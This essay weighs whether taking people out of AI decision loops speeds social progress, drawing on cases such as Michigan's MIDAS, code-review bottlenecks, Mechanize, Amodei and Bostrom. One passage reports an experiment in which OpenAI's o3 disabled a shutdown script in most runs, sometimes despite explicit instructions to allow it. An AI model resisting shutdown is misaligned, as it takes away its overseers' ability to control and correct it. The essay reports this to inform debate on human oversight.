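# Taking people out of the AI loop: does it speed social progress, or does human involvement make progress better?

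## What it means to take people out of the loop

An AI system is usually said to have a "human in the loop" when a person must act or approve before each of its decisions takes effect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three fields that gave the person different jobs. In aviation, the person was there to prevent harm; with autonomous weapons, to authorise the most serious actions; and in machine learning, to provide responses that were used for further training.

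Some writers and companies now argue that human labour, review and approval are the slowest part of AI-driven work, and that removing them would bring cures, knowledge and wealth sooner. Others say that people supply information, correction and goals that the machines lack, so removing them makes the results less valuable. A third group would keep people involved only at a few chosen points.

The argument has become pressing in late 2026 because AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, using software tools) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record from an organisation that tests AI agents, rates each model by the length of task, in an expert's working time, that it completes half the time. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its current tasks cannot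 support reliable figures above 16 hours. People, meanwhile, read no faster than before. Code review used to keep pace, as the engineer Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, have measured what happens when that stops being true. With AI tools the volume of code rose 30%, according to Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, while review time rose 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, and the amount of finished software did not rise significantly. Their November revision covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, as Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports. Some firms are already taking the reviewer out: in a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, which Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents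 are reviewing their own code*, describes, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. (A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey.)

### Three arrangements

A state agency that pays unemployment benefits might use software to look for fraud. When the software flags a claimant whose records do not match, a person or a program must decide whether to accuse the claimant and take the money back.

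With a human in the loop, a caseworker opens the file and must sign before an accusation goes out. With a human on the loop, accusations go out by default, but a caseworker monitors the cases and can stop one. Under full automation, no person takes part in, approves or monitors individual decisions.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. With a gate, a caseworker must press "approve" before an accusation goes out, so none go out on a day when the caseworker is ill. With a switch, the caseworker has ten minutes to press "stop", so on the same day they all go out. The two can look nearly identical on a screen, and an influential scale of automation levels puts them on neighbouring steps. Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role changes completely between those steps, and they are clearly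 right where speed is concerned.

For example, suppose the software flags 1,000 claimants a day and a careful look at a file takes 20 minutes. One caseworker can review 24 files in eight hours. If the caseworker is in the loop, 24 cases are decided that day and 976 wait. If the caseworker is on the loop, all 1,000 accusations go out, and the caseworker has looked carefully at no more than 24. A caseworker in the loop may be tempted to clear the queue by skipping the careful look and signing all 1,000 files at about 29 seconds each. This is nominal review, human review that exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome. Baum and Laux would still place this caseworker in the loop, because no accusation goes out without a click, but they deny that such a person oversees anything.

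Michigan tried fully automating its handling of unemployment fraud. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the state's system, MIDAS, which flagged people for fraud, sent them automated questionnaires, charged them and, if they didn't answer, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest. Even with review, 44% is still a very high error rate. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

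Most real systems mix the arrangements. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver can still set the brakes' sensitivity in advance. Baum and Laux count both that kind of advance control and a weekly audit of past decisions as forms of being on the loop. Both give people real control, but neither involves a person in the individual decision. An agency that audits its accusations well could therefore still have fully automated them.

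The arrangement can also change over the life of a system. Drug-safety work, where staff collect reports of suspected side effects and look for patterns, has rules of thumb for this. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a consensus report from an international council of medical-science organisations, suggests starting with people reviewing a high share of the output and easing off as the system proves itself. If an algorithm that sorts reports by seriousness starts to miss serious ones, people go back to reviewing every report it marked as non-serious until they have understood and dealt with the problem. Leaving people out of any major process altogether requires a risk assessment to justify it. (CIOMS uses "in the loop" a little more loosely, for the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, whether or not the system has to wait.)

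Practitioners in other fields expect the same shift. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to human on the loop as confidence grows. The exception was defence surveillance, where national law requires humans to be responsible for lethal decisions however good the technology gets.

### What the person is there to do

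Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a human in the loop could have, and complain that policymakers rarely say which they want when they require a human. The most obvious role is correcting errors. Others include giving reasons for a decision, being liable for it, deliberately slowing the process down, and preserving a job. Several of these roles are not meant to improve accuracy or speed, and a regulator might want them even if they made decisions somewhat slower and less accurate.

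For the dispute over removing people, five roles matter most.

*Doing the work* is the role that software takes over first. In the benefit office it means comparing the claim with the employer's records.

*Supplying information* is easier to overlook. MIDAS sent its questionnaires to mailboxes that claimants often did not monitor, then took action against those who had not replied. A clerk who knew about the mailboxes would have interpreted the missing replies differently. Crootof and colleagues give a medical example in which a program estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that a blood transfusion is available if needed, but the physician knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one.

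*Checking output*, or verification, means finding out whether a result is correct and does what somebody wanted. Most people picture this role when they hear "human in the loop". People doing it are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

*Setting aims* means deciding what counts as fraud, how many false accusations the agency will tolerate to catch one cheat, and whether to use the software at all. CIOMS has a separate term, "human in command", for the person who makes that last decision. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, warn against lumping aims and checking under the word "judgment". Skill at checking probably fades without practice, but it is not obvious that knowing what you want fades in the same way.

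*Answering for the result* means giving reasons to the person affected, hearing the appeal, and facing the court if it comes to that.

Taking people out of one role does not take them out of the others. MIDAS took over the doing and the checking, but officials had chosen its aims and the state still had to answer for its results. The remaining roles do take on more work, however. Harjot Gill, who runs the code-review company that sponsored the survey in Kerner's article, notes that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Now that code is cheap to produce, that filter has gone, and reviewers have to catch bad ideas as well as bad code. Gill has a commercial interest in saying this because his company sells review tools, but it is plausible that automating the doing weakened the setting of aims and left more problems for checkers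 to catch.

One person may also hold several roles. Somebody who uses a coding agent sets the goal, grants permission for its actions and judges the result, but Mitchell and colleagues stress that the agent produces intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. A person can also remain accountable for a system after losing the means to control it. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system had let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it, and only tiny type showed which station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then spent nearly half a billion dollars putting a modified version of the system on its destroyers. Crootof and colleagues use the case to warn about whom people blame when a machine and its operator fail together.

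### Faster, better, and good for society

The claim that society would progress faster without people in the loop combines three claims, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for the next.

The first is that removing people makes a process faster. This is true only where the person is the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole process. Chen and Stratton's result suggests that review is a bottleneck, which supports removing reviewers. But it also shows that a large speed-up at one step can leave total output about the same, and review may not be the last slow step. CIOMS warns that a weak system may even create more manual work than it saves, because staff must understand its output and then repair it.

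The second claim is that removing people makes the results better, or at least no worse. Michigan gained speed, but its results got worse. Testing this claim requires distinguishing two comparisons. *Augmentation* means that a person using AI does better than the same person without it. *Complementarity* means that the two together do better than either one alone. Suppose a caseworker working alone decides 80 cases in 100 correctly, the software alone gets 90, and the pair gets 86. This is augmentation without complementarity, and an agency that cared only about correct decisions should let the software decide alone. If the pair gets 94 instead, the agency should keep the caseworker involved.

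People who defend human involvement often point to augmentation, in which AI helps people do better work. This supports giving caseworkers software, but the relevant comparison for removing caseworkers is between the two working together and the software alone. Human involvement is less likely to come out ahead in that comparison. Margondai and colleagues conclude from past experiments that a person with AI generally outperforms the person alone but often does worse than the better of the two working alone. Most of those experiments used systems older and simpler than today's.

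Average accuracy can mislead as well, because two systems with the same error rate might do very different amounts of damage. In drug safety, a missed duplicate report does little or no harm, but late detection of a serious side effect in a medicine that millions take could be a disaster.

The third claim, that society gains, does not follow from the other two. A fast and accurate process can pursue a poor aim. CIOMS cautions, in a concept note on its *Working groups* page, that automation focused only on efficiency and financial targets could remove the value people add to drug safety, a system built to work out whether a medicine caused harm in an individual case. Society can also gain when individual results are worse. For example, software that reads side-effect reports slightly less well than a specialist, but reads ten times as many, might find more dangerous drugs.

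### What counts as social progress

Whether society gains from taking people out of the loop depends on what counts as social progress. Narrowly defined, it means more income, better health and more knowledge. By that definition, a person in the loop is only a means to those ends, and should be removed if the software makes fewer mistakes alone, or makes slightly more but saves a great deal of time. The dispute then becomes a matter of measurement, which may still be hard because a change can raise total income while lowering the wages of the people it displaces.

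A broader definition of social progress includes freedom and self-government, meaning that people can get reasons for decisions about them, contest those decisions, and change the rules they live under. Human involvement might then be part of progress itself. Crootof and colleagues report that some people in Europe regard having a human in the decision loop as a fundamental right, because they believe a machine's verdict reduces a person to data. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky rejects that view as "neo-Luddite". Crootof and colleagues also cite a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more to them than who or what made the decision.

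The broader reading can still support taking people out of the loop. A claimant who waits three months for a caseworker's signature has also lost some freedom, and software may treat like cases alike more consistently than tired officials do. But the broader reading changes which evidence could settle the matter. Suppose Michigan had cut its error rate from 93% to 1% but still let nobody explain a decision or hear an appeal. On the narrow reading, that would be a great success. On the broader one, the remaining 1% would have a serious complaint, and the other 99% might too, because they would live under a system they could not question.

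## The case that people slow down beneficial progress

If machines can produce better health, more income and more knowledge by themselves, every step that waits for a person delays something people want, and sometimes something that would save their lives. Mechanize, a company working to automate the whole economy, makes this case with the fewest reservations.

### A robot for every room

In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, reject the idea that society can choose between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. Their example is cleaning a room. A better tool, such as a vacuum or a robotic arm, helps the cleaner, but every room still needs one. If a robot can clean a room by itself, a factory can build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues think the same holds for virtually every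 job.

Suppose a cleaner needs an hour per room and works eight hours a day. Cleaning a thousand rooms a day then takes 125 cleaners, or 63 if a better vacuum halves the time. Better tools would lower the number again, but never to zero. If robots did all the cleaning, no cleaners would be needed, and cleaning another thousand rooms would require no hiring or training.

Requiring people to check every result also makes output depend on the supply of people, as with the caseworker's files. If someone has to inspect each room the robots clean, twice as many robots need twice as many inspectors. Growth economists call a step like this a weak link, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has described human researchers as the bottleneck in machine learning.

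The example gives less support for removing people from setting aims. A tenant who wants the papers on the floor left alone has to tell somebody, but can give that instruction once, for every future cleaning, without slowing anything down. So the argument supports removing people from the cleaning of each room while still letting them decide what counts as clean.

People also want some services to come from other people. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of a concert. Hiring human performers is part of what it means to put on a concert, even if robots could play just as well. This preference may save some jobs, but it won't save a drug reviewer's, because people value that work only for its results.

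### Is full automation inevitable?

Barnett and colleagues also claim that full automation is inevitable, because humanity develops roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order regardless of its choices. They point out that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and British and German engineers ran the first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs, the two societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

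Barnett and colleagues argue that governments may be able to delay a technology like AI but can't do without it for good. Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that countries have turned down, but they say it was easy to give up because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams did the same job for about the same price. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Barnett and colleagues think AI is more like the weapons, since a nation that refused it would quickly fall far behind the rest. They admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but say it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an edge, so one generation of restraint is little evidence that countries will give it up for good.

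In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago finds the history much patchier. He has a commercial interest too, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to act for individual people. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never built a cart or a wheelbarrow. The ancient Greeks made a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex for well over a thousand years. Drago also objects that the theory can't be disproved. If people develop a technology, that confirms the theory, and if they don't, the technology must not have offered a decisive advantage.

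The toy wheels refute the claim that every society invents the same things in the same order, but they are weaker evidence against the claim about AI, which depends on competition. The Aztecs' neighbours had no carts either, whereas a country that kept people in every AI loop would be competing with countries that didn't.

Drago's better example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for it for years when it couldn't compete with coal, and their spending helped make it cheap. So people can sometimes choose which of two rival technologies improves first. Drago hopes for the same with AI that assists workers, and expects huge demand for it from people who want to stay employed. This hope rested partly on the weakness of AI agents in 2025. That reason is much less convincing now that agents often finish a day's worth of software work by themselves, but the general point about subsidies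 still holds.

### Would inevitability be a reason to hurry?

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that full automation will come sooner or later, it doesn't follow that anyone should speed it up. Death is also inevitable, and hardly anyone treats that as a reason to bring it forward.

Their own evidence makes the problem worse, because if Hall had never worked on aluminium, the world would still have had Héroult's process in 1886. The more often inventors duplicate each other, the less difference any one of them makes, and this applies to a company automating jobs as much as to a campaigner trying to stop it. So inevitability weakens the case for joining in about as much as it weakens the case for resisting. At most, an engineer at Mechanize could use it to answer the charge that nobody would automate these jobs otherwise.

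Drago thinks the company undercuts its claim that the outcome is certain by ending the essay with an advertisement for software engineers. He compares this to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to get it started. This isn't quite fair, because Barnett and colleagues leave the timing open and ask readers to accelerate the inevitable. Someone can believe an outcome is certain and still want it sooner. But the case for acceleration then depends on whether sooner is better than later, and inevitability has no bearing on that.

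A faster route to full automation might well be worse. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts a good deal of technological determinism but argues that the route still matters. In Keller's view, Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Keller adds that a faster move to automation increases every risk of the transition because it leaves society less time to plan. The added risk might be worth taking, but somebody has to argue that it is. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, likewise says that there are many possible paths to full automation and that people are choosing between them today.

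### The case that it is desirable

The October essay spends three short paragraphs on the benefits. It predicts material abundance, medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and a burst of invention once the industries behind innovation are fully automated. It also says chronic pain might be eliminated. Keller counts "a paragraph and a half" of possibilities and finds no argument for any of them. That description is about right, and it means the essay gives the least support to the claim its argument most depends on.

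Fifteen days later the same three founders published a longer case, *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). In it they accept that full automation would make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to stay alive. Barnett had already described this danger in January, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). In the passage Drago quotes, he puts the chance at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100.

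Barnett and colleagues think most people would still be far richer after full automation, because wages are only one kind of income. As machines made families wealthier, children stopped working, and society came to see childhood as a time for school and play. In Qatar, migrants make up about 94% of the workforce while citizens receive most of the welfare benefits, including a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. Barnett and colleagues suggest that all of humanity could live as Qatari citizens do, with machines doing the migrants' work. If US GDP grew tenfold and tax revenue grew with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay adults an average of more than $150,000 a year.

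The second "if" in that calculation is a major assumption. Much of US tax revenue comes from wages, which would have collapsed by then, so Congress would have to tax the owners of the machines instead. Barnett and colleagues expect this to happen because governments already redistribute on a huge scale and the rich have failed to stop them. But during that period the rich needed other people to work. Leicht describes a view on which welfare systems and democratic institutions exist only because workers could otherwise strike. If that view is even partly true, past redistribution is a poor guide to a world without workers. Drago points out that most states living off oil have treated their people much worse than Qatar treats its citizens. Barnett and colleagues call the risk of destitution small only for citizens of high-income democracies, who are a minority of the world's population.

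The critics mostly accept that automation would produce the wealth, but they doubt that people with nothing to bargain with would get a share of it.

### What limits progress when intelligence is cheap

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* offers a more careful argument for speed. Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic and trained in biology and neuroscience, imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and exists in millions of copies. He asks how much faster the world would improve with such AI.

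Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both pilots and planes, and if it has run out of planes, more pilots won't help. Extra intelligence likewise helps only until something else becomes the limit, and he lists five things that could hold it back. Some processes in the outside world, such as cell growth, can't be rushed. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where clever theorists wait for results from a few accelerators. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Physical laws set absolute limits. The fifth is what he calls "constraints from humans", which includes laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.

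Only that last item is about people slowing progress, and Amodei doesn't want to remove all such constraints. Many things can't be done without breaking the law, harming people or damaging society, and he says an aligned AI (one with the aims its makers intended) would not want to do them. He considers other constraints wasteful. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, and that the bureaucracy around clinical trials causes needless delay. Even there he expects AI to work within ethical limits, for instance by helping to improve the trial system or by advancing science enough that fewer human trials are needed. He also doesn't think governments should hand economic policy to an AI or replace judges with one.

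His best-known forecast is that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing, drives more than half of the field's progress, and he thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The forecast comes from multiplying 5 to 10 years by this tenfold rate, so it depends on a guess.

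Amodei bases his guess partly on the fact that the same few researchers keep making these discoveries, which suggests that talent is scarce. Many discoveries also could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. And most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many AI researchers could pursue them in parallel. He doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because experiments take time and scientists have to learn from one before designing the next.

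The CRISPR example is persuasive, but it relies on hindsight. Biologists in the 1980s knew of many curious features of bacteria, most of which have not led to anything useful. A machine that had the right idea in 1990 would still have needed people or other machines to run the experiments that distinguished that idea from the wrong ones. Amodei allows for this by having his AI run laboratory robots or direct human staff, as a senior scientist directs graduate students. People would no longer do the thinking, but many would still do the laboratory work, at least at first.

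Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) accepts much of Amodei's essay but predicts slower progress, because human imperfections and existing legal and institutional limits constrain it more than he thinks. A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects instead that he seems to assume AI will stay slightly above the best humans for 5 to 10 years, when it could become radically smarter. Amodei argues in a footnote that smarter AI would run into the same limits, which are not about intelligence. Both objections could be right. If AI goes far beyond human ability while institutions stay as they are, the human steps will account for a larger share of the remaining delay, and the pressure to remove them will grow.

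In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei sounds closer to Mechanize on whether AI progress is inevitable. He calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies held back. But he wants democracies to deny autocracies advanced chips and use the resulting lead of a few years to build AI more carefully.

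In the later essay, Amodei treats time as valuable, which he rarely did in the earlier one. He still expects a century of progress in a decade and still thinks it would be hugely positive, but he warns that the resulting problems could arrive just as quickly. He predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he wants companies to use it to do more with the same staff where they can, partly to gain time. He also fears that autonomous weapons would let a handful of people run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Armies have until now needed many people, which is a protection in this case because soldiers can refuse.

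These positions are consistent with the 2024 essay, because delaying a vaccine that works is different from delaying the arrival of more powerful AI. But they make it awkward to cite him in support of taking people out of every loop.

### What delay costs

The case has moral force because people die during delays. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, which was very fast by normal standards, but Amodei thinks that roughly two months would arguably have been enough.

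Suppose a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year (an invented figure), and extra review delays it by that same gap of seven months.

- Lives lost to the delay if the treatment is good: 10,000 × 7/12, or about 5,800.
- Chance that the treatment is in fact harmful, and that the extra review would catch it: 1 in 10.
- Deaths a harmful treatment would have to cause, before anyone withdrew it, for the review to break even: 9 × 5,833, or about 52,500.

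The lives lost to the delay are multiplied by nine because nine out of ten treatments are good, and delaying those loses lives without preventing any harm. On these figures the review is hard to defend, since doctors would probably notice a harmful treatment long before it had killed 52,500 patients. But if the treatment would save only 100 lives a year, the delay loses 58 lives, the break-even point falls to 525 deaths, and the review looks much more sensible. This fits Amodei's point that real trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes huge studies to tell whether they help. Very effective drugs already get through faster.

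Two quantities in this sum are hard to measure: the harm that review prevents and the harm that delay causes. Amodei gives no estimate of the first, which is hard to count because the deaths that a rejected drug would have caused never happen. The deaths of patients who are waiting for a drug do happen, but their families may never learn that it could have saved them. Advocates on either side can easily leave out the deaths that weaken their case.

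The other is how much of the delay people cause. Suppose that six of the seven months are spent waiting to see which volunteers fall ill, and officials spend the seventh reading the results. Replacing the officials with software would save about 830 lives. Fully automating the approval would not save the other 5,000, because the rest of the delay depends on how fast the disease spreads and how long the trial has to run. A regulator could also shorten the trial, but that would mean accepting weaker evidence, which is a different decision from taking a person out of the loop.

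Critics of Mechanize accept that people slow down beneficial progress. Keller says that children will die because of slower progress, and expects unions to fight self-driving cars that would save millions of people. So the two sides disagree about which delays are worth the harm they cause.

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the same reasoning to the whole of AI. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might prevent most of those deaths. His simplest model compares launching it at once with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills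 everyone, launching gives a longer expected life whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

That number is easy to misuse. It depends on the figure of 1,400 years, and if superintelligence added only 20 years, making 60 in all, the same formula would put the limit at 33%. More importantly, it compares having superintelligence now with never having it, while most people who want human checks on AI are asking for something in between. A person who would accept a dangerous operation over certain death might still wait a month for a better surgeon.

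In Bostrom's later models, waiting lets researchers make AI safer while people go on dying of other causes. If the initial risk is low, the best plan is usually to launch immediately. If it is higher, the best delay is typically a few years, and is long only when the danger is very great and safety research is slow. Very fast safety research shortens the delay because the risk soon falls, and very slow research often shortens it because waiting achieves little. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the delay. For many settings, Bostrom recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

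In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's models count only people who are already alive, so they give no weight to the loss of all future generations. Bostrom warns in the forum version that choosing the best timeline all things considered would require considering other important factors.

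Even if Bostrom's argument is right, it is about when to launch superintelligence, and a society could launch it tomorrow while still requiring a doctor to sign each prescription. In his models, a pause is worthwhile only if the risk falls during it. By similar reasoning, a required signature that delays treatment should have to prevent more harm than the delay causes.

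## The case that human judgement adds value and corrects errors

Waiting for a person to sign off is worthwhile only if that person adds something the software lacks, which might be knowledge that nobody has entered into a computer.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is about particular times and places and is spread among millions of people. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. By the time a planner had collected that fact, the ship would have left. Software that makes decisions from a database has the same problem, as MIDAS did with the mailboxes that claimants rarely checked.

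The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. They can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, without being able to explain how. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think organisations depend heavily on such tacit knowledge. They expect that AI will have to learn it separately in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation, partly because firms and patients are reluctant to share their data.

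The best reply is that computers learned to recognise faces very well from examples, without anyone explaining how it is done. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends this to work in general. It argues that a task becomes automatable once someone can measure it, however complex it is and however much education it used to require, and that experts are speeding this up. When a lawyer corrects a contract that an AI drafted, the correction becomes training data for the next version. Lawyers as a group might do better to keep their knowledge to themselves, but any one of them can sell it, and if one refuses, a competitor will take the money. The paper calls this the "codifier's curse".

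Records capture Polanyi's tacit knowledge better than Hayek's knowledge of particular circumstances. An AI might learn from ten thousand old contracts what a good lawyer would object to, but not that the client's finance director resigned this morning. Somebody has to notice that and pass it on, and people may stop doing so when they no longer make the decision. Catalini and colleagues describe a 2020 economic model by Susan Athey and others in which workers make less effort to find things out when an AI usually decides. In that model, a firm can do better by leaving the decision with a person, even if the AI predicts more accurately.

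An AI agent that could phone the client and ask would obtain some of this local knowledge. The argument that human judgement is needed for it is therefore strongest where facts change quickly and the people who know them have little reason to tell a machine.

### Deciding what counts as success

Someone also has to decide what a system should aim for, and no measure captures everything that person cares about. Catalini and colleagues give the example of a tutoring program that developers tune for student satisfaction. The program can score well by handing out answers, which students like but learn less from. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

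Clearer instructions help, but they may not be enough. In an experiment that Catalini and colleagues recount, researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and a script that would shut it down partway through. The model disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7. They attribute this mainly to training that rewards finishing the task, rather than to a survival instinct.

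People can't always set an AI system's aims once and then leave it to run. A tenant who wants the papers on the floor left alone may remember to mention them only after a cleaning robot has thrown some away. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that anyone who has paid another firm to write software knows how much of the work goes into specifying what they want. Aims usually need revising, so somebody has to keep checking results, though not necessarily each one before it takes effect.

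Catalini and colleagues expect AI to get much better at spotting opportunities and choosing the best action, which other economists have treated as a lasting human speciality. They think a narrower problem will remain. A person may recognise good work when they see it but be unable to write down a test for it, and someone who can judge one AI agent's work this way can't judge a hundred agents' work at once.

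People also disagree about some aims. Claimants and taxpayers, for example, disagree about how many innocent claimants a state may accuse in order to catch one cheat, and a better forecast of who is cheating doesn't settle that.

### New work and bargaining power

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) looks at what kind of AI companies build, and concludes that tools which let people do new things create more value than machines which copy what people already do. Brynjolfsson imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had built machines 3,500 years ago that could do every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but they would not have lived nearly as well or as long as people do today, because there is a limit to the value of having more of the same goods, such as clay pots. Most of the value created since then came from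 new goods and services, which also brought new kinds of work. About 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

This is a good argument against copying today's tasks, but it doesn't show that people have to perform new ones. Daedalus's machines herded sheep and made pots. If they had also been better than any Greek at inventing things, they might have replaced bloodletting with antibiotics. Barnett and colleagues expect this kind of AI, so the Greek example doesn't count against their view.

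Brynjolfsson's argument about power holds despite that objection. An employer can't take the knowledge out of a worker's head, so a worker with useful knowledge can demand good pay and some say in how things are done. Once the knowledge is in a computer, a company can own it, copy it and gather it in one place. A fully automated economy could still share its wealth widely, but the people receiving it would have little leverage if those in control changed their minds. Brynjolfsson calls this situation the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by whether they could pass for human.

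He compares it to free trade. Economists promised that trade would make countries richer and that the winners could compensate workers who lost their jobs. The winners became more powerful and mostly didn't compensate them. This precedent counts against the hope that everyone could live like a citizen of Qatar, which would require a much larger transfer than the one rich democracies failed to make.

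Brynjolfsson also thinks governments push firms towards replacing people. Suppose two companies each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both owe corporate tax, but only the first generates payroll taxes and income taxes on wages. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

The size of this push matters because it could affect wages. In a 2018 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Catalini and colleagues summarise, automation removes workers from some tasks while new tasks create demand for them elsewhere, and wages depend on which happens faster. Acemoglu has forecast that AI would raise productivity by less than 0.53% over ten years, largely because many remaining tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success to learn from. That forecast looks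 very low now that agents can do a day's software work, but tasks without a clear measure of success are still harder to automate.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb object that "one person's substitute is another's complement", according to You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Turing Trap*. Software that diagnoses skin conditions might replace part of a dermatologist's job but also let a nurse treat patients who used to need a dermatologist. A government that taxed "replacement" and subsidised "assistance" would struggle to classify such software.

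Bargaining power also comes from being hard to replace. A caseworker who signs 1,000 files a day without reading them has a job but very little power, because anyone could do it. The exception is a person with real authority to refuse, like the soldiers Amodei has in mind when he worries about armies of drones. So Brynjolfsson's argument supports giving people valuable work or a real veto, but not review in name only.

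### Finding faults by going slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity did, over decades. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electric power because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor consider some of this slowness useful, since many faults appear only when people use a system for real work.

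One example is a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In old records, this indicated that the patient had sepsis. On a real ward, the tool was supposed to raise the alarm before any doctor had acted, so it didn't have this information.

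Testing the tool on more old records from the same source would probably have repeated the mistake. A trial in one hospital, with doctors checking its alarms against their patients' conditions, would have exposed the problem while it could harm only a few people. The need to limit harm is also why self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, while AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself, needed only hours. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, but developers of self-driving cars had to be satisfied that they were safe at each stage before putting more on the road.

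Narayanan and Kapoor consider it extreme to require a human in every loop, and expect that doing so would lead people either to approve everything without looking or to lose to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, live monitoring, limited permissions, actions that people can reverse, and circuit breakers like those that stock exchanges adopted after automated trading contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010. In their later guide, which 4o4-ai's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarises, they stress that benefits and risks both arise when people put AI to use, which leaves many points where someone can intervene.

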